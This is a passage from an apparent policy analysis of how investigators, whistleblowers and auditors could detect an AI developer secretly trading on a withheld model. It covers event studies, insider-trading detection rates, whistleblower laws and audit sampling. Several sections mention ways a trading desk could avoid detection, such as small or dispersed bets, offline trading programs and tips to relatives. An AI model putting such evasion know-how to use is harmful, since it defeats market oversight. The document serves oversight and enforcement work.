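On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said in a blog post that its Claude Code tool could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language. Many banks, insurers and governments run COBOL software on IBM mainframes. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest daily fall since October 2000, according to a Reuters report by Thomas (2026), *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anybody traded on advance knowledge of the post.

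An event study estimates how much of a price change came from an announcement. The analyst first takes a baseline period, often the previous year, and measures how the share usually moved with the market:

normal return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − normal return

Here β is how far the share typically moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. Suppose IBM's α is zero, its β is 0.8 and the market fell 1% that day. The normal return would be −0.8% and the abnormal return −12.4%. If IBM's daily abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.5%, that is more than eight standard deviations, far too large to be ordinary daily variation. With a β of 1.2, the abnormal return would still be −12.0%.

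The choice of market index also matters. *IBM Stocks Slide 13% After Anthropic Claims Faster COBOL Modernization* (Munene, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones index fell more than 820 points. IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so its own fall helped pull the index down. A broader index would be a better benchmark.

Other news is a bigger problem. Shares in CrowdStrike and Datadog also fell that day, as investors considered a new security tool from Anthropic. Software shares had been falling for months because of fears about AI, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Wall Street had panicked at every recent report of AI "learning a new trick". If similar software companies fell 4% that day, measuring IBM against them would shrink its abnormal return to about −9%. But Anthropic's announcements may have caused some of that 4%, so −9% could understate their effect on IBM.

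IBM's shares had also been falling before the post. *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) put their loss for February at 27%, including the 13% fall, so they must have lost about 16% earlier in the month. A fall before bad news can be a sign of insider selling, but here the industry-wide fears are a plausible explanation. The earlier losses can also distort the baseline, because an analyst who used only those weeks would treat a loss of more than 1% a day as normal.

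### Searching for trades before an announcement

Once an analyst has established that an announcement moved a share price, an investigator can look for earlier trades that profited from it. Before bad news, these include short sales and purchases of put options, which gain value when a share falls. Suppose that the day before an announcement, a customer who has never traded the company's options spends $2 million on puts that expire in a week. That is much more suspicious than a pension fund's regular monthly sale of shares.

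Even a careful search will flag many innocent people. If 50,000 customers traded a company's shares in the week before an announcement, and the investigator flags the 1% whose trades were most unusual for them, the list will contain 500 names. Some may have used public news to guess what was coming. Anyone who bet against IBM at the start of February 2026 would have made money by the end of 23 February, even if their reasons had nothing to do with COBOL.

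Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single flag. Suppose the same 50,000 customers, all innocent, trade before three unrelated announcements by one developer, and each has a 1% chance of being flagged each time. The expected number flagged all three times is 50,000 × 0.01³, or 0.05. Investigators can check for repeated flags because the audit trail gives each customer a lasting identifier.

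A developer could evade the test by using a different company for each bet or by keeping its bets small compared with normal trading. If investors trade $200 million of the tax-software company's shares on a typical day, an extra $6.7 million adds only about 3%.

### How much insider trading goes undetected

Regulators know how many cases they prosecute but not how many they miss. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, estimated the missing number from 453 American cases that involved mergers or quarterly earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016. The difficulty is that only the combined result is visible:

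chance of prosecution = chance of insider trading × chance of detecting it

If regulators prosecute insider trading in 5% of mergers, it may occur in 5% of them and always be caught, or occur in 50% and be caught one time in ten. To distinguish how often it occurs from how often it is caught, Patel and Putniņš looked for facts that should affect only one of the two. Heavy trading in a share makes an illegal trade easier to hide, so it should affect the decision to trade. The number of prosecutions over the following year should affect only detection, because the trader couldn't have known it in advance. They then estimated both probabilities together, a method known as detection-controlled estimation.

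| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Share with insider trading | 19.8% (16.2% to 22.8%) | 5.1% (3.1% to 8.9%) |
| Share of that trading detected and prosecuted | 13.8% (12.0% to 15.8%) | 14.3% (11.1% to 16.6%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are valid only if the model is right. The results changed little when Patel and Putniņš removed or redefined individual variables. But their model predicts prosecutions in 3% to 4% of mergers, while the actual figure was 5.4%. Dividing 5.4% by 19.8% gives a detection rate of about 28%, twice the model's estimate.

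The method also has to separate the chance that insider trading happens from the chance that it is detected, and the facts it uses may not separate them as cleanly as it requires. Patel and Putniņš treat unusual trading volume just before an announcement as affecting only detection. But a trader who plans a large purchase may expect it to cause unusual volume, and may decide not to trade for that reason.

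As one check, they compared their yearly estimates for mergers with the number of informal inquiries that regulators opened. The correlation was 0.30, which they call strong, but with only 21 years of data, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. A second check provides better support. The announcements that their model rated as more likely to involve insider trading also had more unusual trading beforehand.

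Other researchers have found many more suspicious cases than prosecutions. The SEC had litigated only about 4.7% of the 1,859 merger deals in a study described by Fortune (2014). A later study by some of the same researchers, which Patel and Putniņš discuss, found unusual options trading before 25% of mergers. Rumours and good guesses could explain some of this trading, but the count would also leave out any insiders who bought shares instead of options.

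Using detection-controlled estimation, Katselas and Osborne (2025) estimated in *Insider trading footprints* that 17.8% of Australian merger announcements involved insider trading and that regulators detected 29.6% of it. Even the cases that regulators caught left very little trace in prices before earnings announcements, so a search for unusual price movements could miss similar trades.

Newer software may find patterns that older methods miss. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025), in *Needles in a haystack*, searched 2.9 million trades that company insiders had reported to the SEC, looking for groups whose trades appeared coordinated. But those reports cover executives, directors and major shareholders trading their own company's shares, so a developer that bet against another company would normally not appear in them.

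No study has measured insider trading around AI announcements. Patel and Putniņš found that insider trading before mergers was more likely when the news was more valuable and more advisers knew about it. An AI launch that could reduce another company's value by billions, and that hundreds of employees know about, has both features. However, the detection rate for insider trading around earnings announcements rose during their study period, from under 3% in the late 1990s to around 30% by 2016. They think this was partly because the SEC began to reward whistleblowers in 2010.

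At a detection rate of 14%, the lack of a prosecution would lower the estimated probability that a developer trades illegally before its announcements only slightly, from 5% to about 4.3%.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

If the twelve-person desk analyses companies better than other investors do, an investigator has no announcement around which to look for suspicious trades. The investigator would instead have to ask whether the desk's profits are too good to be luck.

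The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is a trader's average yearly return above a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that return. A fund that beats government bonds by 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. After *T* years, the uncertainty in its average return is the volatility divided by √*T*. The t-statistic, which compares the average with its uncertainty, is therefore roughly:

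t = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Researchers often treat a t-statistic of 2 as the minimum for ruling out luck. After one year, the fund's average return of 10% has an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, so t is 1. After four years, the uncertainty falls to 5 points and t reaches 2.

A t-statistic of 2 is too low a standard for an investigator who searches through many firms. Among 1,000 trading firms with no skill, about 23 would reach it by luck. A threshold of about 3.9 would limit the chance of wrongly picking out even one of them to 5%.

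| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 2 | Time to reach t = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 11 months |

These times assume that the trader's skill and risks stay the same. Some strategies earn a little almost every month and then lose a great deal at once, as an earthquake insurer does. Their records can look excellent for years before the loss.

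A developer's lead over its rivals may also be too short for trading records to reveal an advantage. To reach a t-statistic of 2, its trading desk needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 if it has sole use of the model for six months, and almost 6 if it has only six weeks. Wang's one-year trading tests had the same problem.

Firms that make thousands of small, unrelated trades can achieve such high ratios because their gains and losses largely cancel out. If the invented desk made $1 billion a year with a volatility of $250 million, its Sharpe ratio would be 4, and an investigator with its full accounts could rule out luck within months. An outsider with only its Form 13F reports couldn't calculate the ratio, because those reports omit most of the trades.

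### Connecting the profits to a model

Proof that a trading desk is skilled doesn't show where its skill comes from. A withheld model could produce the same profits as better data, faster connections, lower costs, unusually good analysts, a public model with well-designed research tools, or illegal tips.

The timing of a trading desk's profits could help narrow down their cause. If the desk started making money in the week that a developer's staff first got a model, and stopped when the public got it, the model would be a plausible cause. But comparing two periods takes more evidence than measuring one. The desk's Sharpe ratio would have to rise by about 8 for an analyst to show a change between the six weeks before the model arrived and the six weeks after. A change in the market could also explain the profits, and an analyst who tries enough release dates will eventually find one that fits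 by chance.

An investigator would need more direct evidence linking the trading to the developer. Ownership records could show that the developer controls the trading company, and bank records could show where the company's starting money came from and where its profits went. Employment records might show that the same people worked for both. These records would establish who was behind the trading, but not that it relied on the withheld model, because the company could be using a model that anyone can rent.

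The strongest evidence would come from matching the desk's orders to the developer's logs of who used the withheld model. Suppose the desk places 200 orders a day, and 180 of them come within ten seconds after a logged request about the same company. If the developer's staff ask the model about each company once an hour on average, at random times, an unrelated request would fall in that window for only about 0.3% of orders, or fewer than one order a day.

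The SEC can get the orders from the audit trail and subpoena the usage logs. But it normally needs some reason to suspect a violation before it opens an investigation, and high profits alone are weak grounds for suspicion.

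## What employees can report and who is protected

A developer's employees may know that a trading desk exists, which company places its orders and which model the desk uses. By reporting this, they could give the SEC the grounds it needs to open an investigation. Whether they tell a regulator depends partly on which laws would protect them from losing their jobs.

### How many people would know

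*How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research essay by Buck and Anders, estimates how much people learn by joining a frontier AI company. Buck's median guess is that the inside information is worth as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff Buck asked gave a similar figure. Joining as a technical employee probably closes more than half the knowledge gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. But employees learn little about other companies, and some secrets at their own company stay within one team.

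Thousands of employees may know how capable a withheld model is because they use it every day, but far fewer would need to know about a trading desk that secretly profits from it. Suppose each person who knows about the desk has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 98%. If only the desk's twelve traders know, the chance is about 22%. Traders who share in the profits may be less willing to talk, and if each has only a 0.5% chance of reporting, the overall chance falls to about 6%. The 2% and 0.5% rates are informal guesses.

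Stix and colleagues recommend that companies limit access to their most advanced internal models according to need. This makes the models harder to steal or misuse, but fewer people would notice an odd use. If the trading desk belongs to a separate affiliate, its traders might not know which model answers their questions, and the developer's engineers would see the questions but not the trades.

The lack of employee reports is therefore weak evidence that no desk exists. If an existing desk had a 22% chance of being reported within a year, a year without a report would lower a 5% estimate that one exists only to about 4%.

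### An engineer finds the desk

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the servers on which staff use a withheld model. While tracing a slowdown, she finds twelve accounts that send thousands of requests a day about listed companies. They could belong to a team testing a product for banks, but a friend in finance tells her the company is trading with its own money. She has found the hypothetical trading desk that makes $1 billion a year. She doesn't know whether the directors approved it or what the company has told investors.

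The table compares the channels she might use. The federal AI bill is only a proposal.

| Channel | Who has protection | What qualifies | Remedy for retaliation | Confidentiality | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's internal line | People named in its policy | Subjects listed in its policy | Depends on the laws below | Varies | None |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Anonymous internal line at large developers | None |
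| California's general law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of federal, state or local law | Lawsuit, court orders, fines up to $10,000 | No guarantee | None |
| SEC programme | Employees who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | Reinstatement, double back pay | Anonymous through a lawyer | 10% to 30% of money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors | Fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Limited | None |
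| CFTC programme | Employees who report to the CFTC | Violations of commodities law | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Anonymous through a lawyer | Same as the SEC's |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and people who help them | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer | Duty to protect identity | None required |
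| Federal AI bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or a neglected danger | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Employer learns of any retaliation complaint | None |
| Press | Nobody under the American laws above; some people in the EU | Anything newsworthy | Usually none | The reporter's promise | None |

### The company's own line

The engineer could start by telling her manager or using the company's internal reporting line. This would work best if the twelve employees on the desk were risking the company's money without permission, because the directors would want to know. If the chief executive had approved the desk, her report might go to the people responsible for it.

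The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies can probably work out who made an anonymous internal report, and that the act doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. In the engineer's case, the company would only have to check who had recently opened the server records.

The company's whistleblowing policy also has to cover the engineer's report. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), based on a questionnaire for AI companies, includes "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices" among the subjects that staff might report. A policy with this wording would cover her report if her employer had told customers that it never traded, but if it had said nothing about trading, there might be no discrepancy to report.

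### California's two laws

SB 53's strongest protections are for "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of a covered employee could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who secures the model's servers might therefore be a covered employee, but a trader or an accountant probably wouldn't be.

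Even if the engineer is a covered employee, SB 53 doesn't protect a report about ordinary trading. According to the text on FindLaw, the act protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The trading desk poses no such danger, and the company can leave it out of its SB 53 reports without violating the act.

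California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to her. It covers every employee and violations of any federal, state or local law, according to a separate commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. If she reasonably believes that the trades broke securities law, she can tell a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, even if she turns out to be wrong. But if the company's lawyers show her why the trades are lawful, she may find it harder to argue that her belief was still reasonable.

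If the company fires a covered employee for a report that SB 53 protects, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can block retaliation while the case continues. The $10,000 fine is a much weaker deterrent, because it is only 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large under the act.

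### The SEC and CFTC programmes

An engineer who suspected securities fraud could report it to the SEC. Anyone can apply for an award under the SEC's whistleblower programme, but only employees need protection from retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. If the engineer told her manager first and lost her job before reporting to the SEC, she couldn't claim the act's double back pay.

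The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee who makes an internal report if the employer's shares are listed. It covers reports of shareholder fraud, wire fraud and breaches of SEC rules, among other things. Anthropic's employees have been able to use it since the company listed in November 2026. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries and affiliates in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

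The act would now cover employees of a trading desk inside a consolidated subsidiary. It might not cover employees of a private fund owned by the chief executive, because the fund's results don't appear in the developer's accounts. Those employees could still report to the SEC and receive an award.

Suppose the engineer finds that the desk used a draft merger agreement from a law firm's confidential files and made $12 million. The SEC could recover the profit and seek a penalty of up to three times as much, for a total of up to $48 million. If it collected the full amount, an award of 10% to 30% would be $4.8 million to $14.4 million. There would be no award in a case below the $1 million threshold, such as Panuwat's, which brought a fine of $321,000.

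The CFTC has a similar programme for futures, swaps and commodities fraud. The engineer would use it if the desk had traded bitcoin futures on a rival's confidential discovery, or if a colleague had used company secrets to bet on a prediction market. She could send the same information to both agencies without first working out which was the right one.

### European law

The EU's whistleblower directive could help an engineer in Dublin, but would do little for a colleague who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract. It covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also covers relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. SB 53 doesn't cover family members, so a Dublin engineer married to another employee of the same developer would have more protection under the directive.

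The directive covers breaches of the Market Abuse Regulation, so the colleague could report the bet against the tax-software company if the company's shares were listed in the EU. It also covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them. That could include an arrangement designed to get around the trading rules, but ordinary analysis of public data still wouldn't be a breach.

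The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. Developers' employees can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office would be a suitable place to report that a developer had hidden a model's use when submitting a required Model Report, but not to report trading in itself.

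### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation". The term includes any violation of federal law, including financial crimes, that a company commits while developing or using AI. If a developer's trading desk used a withheld model to trade on stolen information, an engineer could report it to a regulator, a member of Congress or her manager. The bill defines an employer as anyone who pays the worker, so it would also protect staff at a chief executive's private fund.

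An employee could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. A lawful trading desk would rarely pose such a danger. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words about an appropriate response because a company could defeat a claim by pointing to any response, however weak.

The bill offers no award. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually creates awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

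### The press

A reporter can publish a story about secret trading even if nobody broke the law. But the engineer would take a large risk by talking to one, because SB 53 doesn't protect public disclosure. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't either, according to the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action.

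AI company employees do talk to the press. Mills found more than two dozen sources for the Axios report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) writes that some of the alarm in that report is genuine and some may be public relations. Readers can't easily separate the two when the sources are anonymous, but a reporter who knows their names can check whether they had access to the information.

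Employees can also speak publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the technology in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) say his resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate safety bill. A public warning can therefore influence lawmakers without identifying any offence, but the employer will know who gave it and may blame them.

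### When the secret is lawful

If the desk trades only on its model's analysis of public documents, which is normally lawful in the United States, the engineer may have no violation to report. The SEC could close the file without imposing a penalty, in which case she would receive no award. California's general law would protect her only while she reasonably believed that the trades were illegal, and SB 53 and the federal bill wouldn't cover a report on this subject.

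The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a company's trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If an engineer sent a senator confidential records of her company's profits from a withheld model only because she thought the practice was unfair, she couldn't rely on that immunity.

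Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition letter that makes a similar point about AI safety. The signatories supported Grassley's bill but opposed trading it for a ban on state AI laws. They argued that the bill couldn't be fully effective without meaningful AI laws whose violations employees could report.

The engineer might still find a violation in what the company said about the desk. If it had told investors that all its income came from customers, it might have committed securities fraud even though every trade was lawful. A friend in accounting might know that managers had recorded trading profits as software sales. At a listed company, the friend could report this to the audit committee, which must accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting.

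An engineer may not have seen the accounts, and an accountant may not know what the servers were doing, so each could have only half of a reportable case. They would have to compare notes, which confidentiality rules may discourage, or both speak to the same lawyer or regulator.

### Confidentiality agreements and shares

In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

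In a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's earlier agreements had made staff give up any right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had removed the ban on criticism from its departure paperwork.

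OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also forbidden frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures it protects or reporting violations under California's general law. A current employee therefore has clearer rights than Kokotajlo had, at least when reporting something illegal.

SEC Rule 21F-17 already forbade companies, including private ones, to impede anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its departure agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards. In September 2024, seven listed companies agreed to pay more than $3 million in total over similar terms. The engineer can therefore report suspected fraud to the SEC even if her contract forbids it. She would still need a lawyer's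 advice about which documents to take.

Even without a confidentiality agreement, an employer can pressure staff, because much of their pay comes as shares they receive over several years. Suppose the company fires the engineer, who would have earned $300,000 in salary and $1.2 million in shares over the next year. Double back pay would be $3 million if a court counted the shares, but only $600,000, or 40% of what she lost, if it counted salary alone. Gitau and colleagues say courts haven't settled how to treat shares an employee hasn't yet earned.

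Immigrants may have even more to lose. After losing a job, an engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or change status. Money from a court case would arrive much too late to help her stay.

### When the employer has another explanation

Outsiders can find it hard to recognise retaliation, as they did when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company had objected to his communication with METR, an outside evaluator, even though this was part of his job.

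*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by three critics of the firings, gives more of the researchers' side. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an error by OpenAI's IT department, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

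OpenAI hasn't published enough evidence for outsiders to decide who is right, and the dispute doesn't concern trading, but the engineer would face a similar problem. To find the desk, she looked at records of other employees' requests, so her employer could say it fired her for opening them. SB 53 also lists only the state's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem as recipients, not outside evaluators.

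Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, which OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes as a significant trade-off for lawmakers. An employee who accuses a company of unlawful trading may be wrong, and if the employee posts the trading desk's methods online as proof, competitors can copy them. A confidential report to a regulator causes much less damage, which is a good reason to protect such reports more strongly than public ones.

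### Do employees know and trust the channels?

There is little public evidence about how AI staff view their employers' whistleblowing systems. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports interviews in which many current and former insiders didn't know, understand or trust these systems. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually worried, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

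The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) developed a wider staff survey with Coventry University and said it would publish a report. AIWI also advises potential whistleblowers and campaigns for better laws. It promised not to rank companies, which gives employees less reason to make their employer look good or bad, but people with a grievance may still be more likely to respond.

Researchers can at least examine companies' whistleblowing policies. In the summer of 2025, *Call on AI Companies* found that five of six companies hadn't published theirs. The Future of Life Institute's survey that July listed OpenAI's policy as public and xAI's as private. Some companies have since published their policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

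In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored eight companies. Five got zero for protections specific to AI safety, and all eight got zero for comprehensive training. A low score may partly reflect what a company keeps private. Managers can also ignore a good written policy, so the scores don't measure how companies treat people who use their reporting channels.

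### What happens to reports

The SEC programme has a much longer record. In the year to September 2024, the agency received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 people. Excluding those two people's tips, that is roughly one award for every 230 tips, but this isn't a success rate because most of the awards concerned tips from earlier years. The average award was $5.4 million, raised by a few very large ones.

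These figures show that the SEC pays people who help it win large cases, but not how many good tips it missed or how many whistleblowers lost their jobs. Patel and Putniņš provide better evidence that the programme works. They linked the SEC's awards to a rise in the detection of insider trading, though other changes in enforcement could also have contributed.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than the SEC did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Most of these cases predate today's protections, and all predate the SEC's whistleblower awards. Employees who kept their names secret may also have fared better.

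AIWI has reviewed the cases of six publicly named whistleblowers from AI companies. All six had tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something. Six cases are too few for a general conclusion, and cases that led to change are more likely to become well known, so reports that achieved nothing may be missing from the review.

### What a witness can prove

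Despite these problems, an insider can provide direct evidence of purpose, which outside records rarely can. A computing log might show that a model read a shipping company's accounts, and a trading record might show that somebody bought the company's shares. The engineer's friend could say that the desk asked for the analysis to make the trade, and name the manager who approved it.

The engineer could also tell investigators which company places the desk's orders. The SEC could then trace that company's trades and demand the matching model logs before the developer deletes them. Even if she had no documents, the names and dates she remembered could save months of searching.

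A credible witness can be much stronger evidence of a secret trading desk than a suspicious job advertisement. Suppose that in a given year, such a witness would come forward at 20% of developers with a secret desk, and an equally convincing witness who was mistaken or lying would come forward at 0.1% of developers without one. The likelihood ratio would be 200, enough to raise a 5% probability of a secret desk to about 91%. The ratio would be much lower if the witness had only heard about the desk from others, or could have mistaken a product test for live trading.

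### Proposed repairs

Gitau and colleagues propose several changes to Grassley's bill to make it safer for the engineer to speak. The bill would explicitly cover lost shares and threats to an employee's immigration status. If a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, a court would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. A company could avoid this presumption by waiting more than 90 days, but the employee could still try to show that the report contributed to the decision.

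They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. Based on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, the maximum for a company of its size would be above $332 million, compared with $10,000 under California's law. No board would ignore a fine that large, but a court would need discretion to impose much less for a minor breach.

Gitau and colleagues would bring in more witnesses by protecting outside evaluators who have access to a private AI system under a written agreement, and employees who help a colleague make a report. The second protection could help the engineer and the accountant combine what they know. The bill would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

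A separate proposal could help expose hidden commercial use outside financial markets. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces a bill to protect and reward people who report violations of consumer-protection or competition law to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no comprehensive programme of this kind. The bill could cover an employee who reported that a developer had secretly offered a freight company early access to its model in exchange for dropping a rival supplier, if the deal broke competition law.

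None of these changes would give the engineer a violation to report if the trading desk is lawful. Lawmakers could change that by requiring developers to disclose trading with withheld models, as one of the possible rules for insider trading would. She could then report a failure to disclose, even if every trade was legal. She would also be eligible for an SEC award if Congress put the duty in securities law and the penalty exceeded $1 million.

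A developer that had published a ban on such trading could, without waiting for Congress, let staff and contractors report any breach to an outside body it doesn't control. This permission would protect the engineer only if she could enforce it, so the developer would need to write it into its employment contracts.

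## What auditors and inspectors could check inside a developer

If a witness reports a trading desk, investigators still have to confirm it from the developer's records. Someone with a legal right to those records could also look for a desk that no witness has reported. No American agency routinely inspects AI developers for hidden trading desks. The SEC examines registered brokers and investment advisers even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing, but a developer that trades only its own money usually won't be registered as either.

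### The records an examiner would need

Bank examiners rely on on-site reviews, documents and interviews with managers, according to PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025). An examiner looking for hidden commercial use of a withheld model would work in much the same way, with these records:

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Register of models | Which withheld models exist, including retrained and unrestricted versions | An engineer saves a new version without registering it |
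| Access list | Which staff, affiliates and programs may use each model | Several people share an account |
| Prompt and output logs | What somebody asked, when, and what the model answered | The developer deletes old logs |
| Internal billing codes | Which project paid for the computing | A manager charges trading to a research project |
| Brokerage accounts | What the company bought and sold | An affiliate or an owner holds the account |
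| Affiliate contracts | Who outside the company may use the model, and what they pay | The parties never wrote the deal down |
| Staff interviews | Why somebody made a request | Staff forget, guess or lie |

The examiner can check some of these records against others. For example, a search of the company's storage for model weights could find versions missing from the register, and the cloud provider's monthly chip-hours could show whether the logs leave out a large amount of computing.

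### Tracing a request to a trade

Suppose the developer with the hypothetical twelve-person trading desk has to give an examiner full access. Over three months, staff and affiliates sent the withheld model 200 million requests, of which 400,000, or 0.2%, came from the desk. If the examiner draws 1,500 requests at random, the chance that at least one came from the desk is 1 − 0.998^1,500, or about 95%.

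One request in the sample is for an estimate of a shipping company's next quarterly profit. The access list shows that it came from a finance employee's account. The billing code is for "forecasting tests", so the examiner asks the project's manager for the results. A real test would have produced scores comparing the model's estimates with the profits companies later announced, but the manager has none.

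The examiner then gets statements from the developer's brokers, which show that the developer bought $3 million of the shipping company's shares eleven minutes after the request. That could be a coincidence, so the examiner compares the account's other requests with the developer's other orders and finds the same pattern hundreds of times. The profits appear in the developer's books as investment income. The examiner has now traced a request to a user, a project and revenue, and can compare these findings with what the developer told its investors and customers.

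Most traces would end much sooner, at a software change or a research result. If the average trace took two hours, ten examiners could finish all 1,500 in about seven and a half weeks. At $200 an hour, the work would cost $600,000, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford.

If an audit like this found nothing, that would be fairly strong evidence that the developer is not secretly profiting from the model. If examiners recognised every request from the desk, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of secret profiting from 5% to about 0.3%. If they recognised only half of those requests, it would lower the probability to about 1.2%. Both figures hold only if the logs are complete and the desk uses the model regularly.

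### Where the trail could be incomplete

A trading desk could profit for a year from a withheld model it used for only one afternoon. If a trader had the model write a trading program in January and then ran the program on an ordinary server, an examiner who sampled requests from March would find no sign of it. The same could happen if staff used the withheld model's answers to train a smaller model for trading. The examiner would have to ask where the company's trading software came from and search the older logs to catch either case.

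AI agents also make it harder to connect a request to a person. An employee can give one instruction that starts thousands of agents, each sending requests from a program's account. The developer would need to record who started each agent, which seems feasible if it keeps good logs. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI reconstructed its agents' activity and brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

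Some trades would leave no trace in the company's accounts. An employee could read the model's answer on a screen and tell a relative, who would place the trade from home. The examiner would also need access to the books of affiliates and owners, such as a chief executive's private fund.

### Internal auditors

A developer could check its own use of withheld models through an internal audit department. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes one like those that banks and listed companies already have. Its chief would report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work the department examines. The board would approve an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, based on the company's most serious risks.

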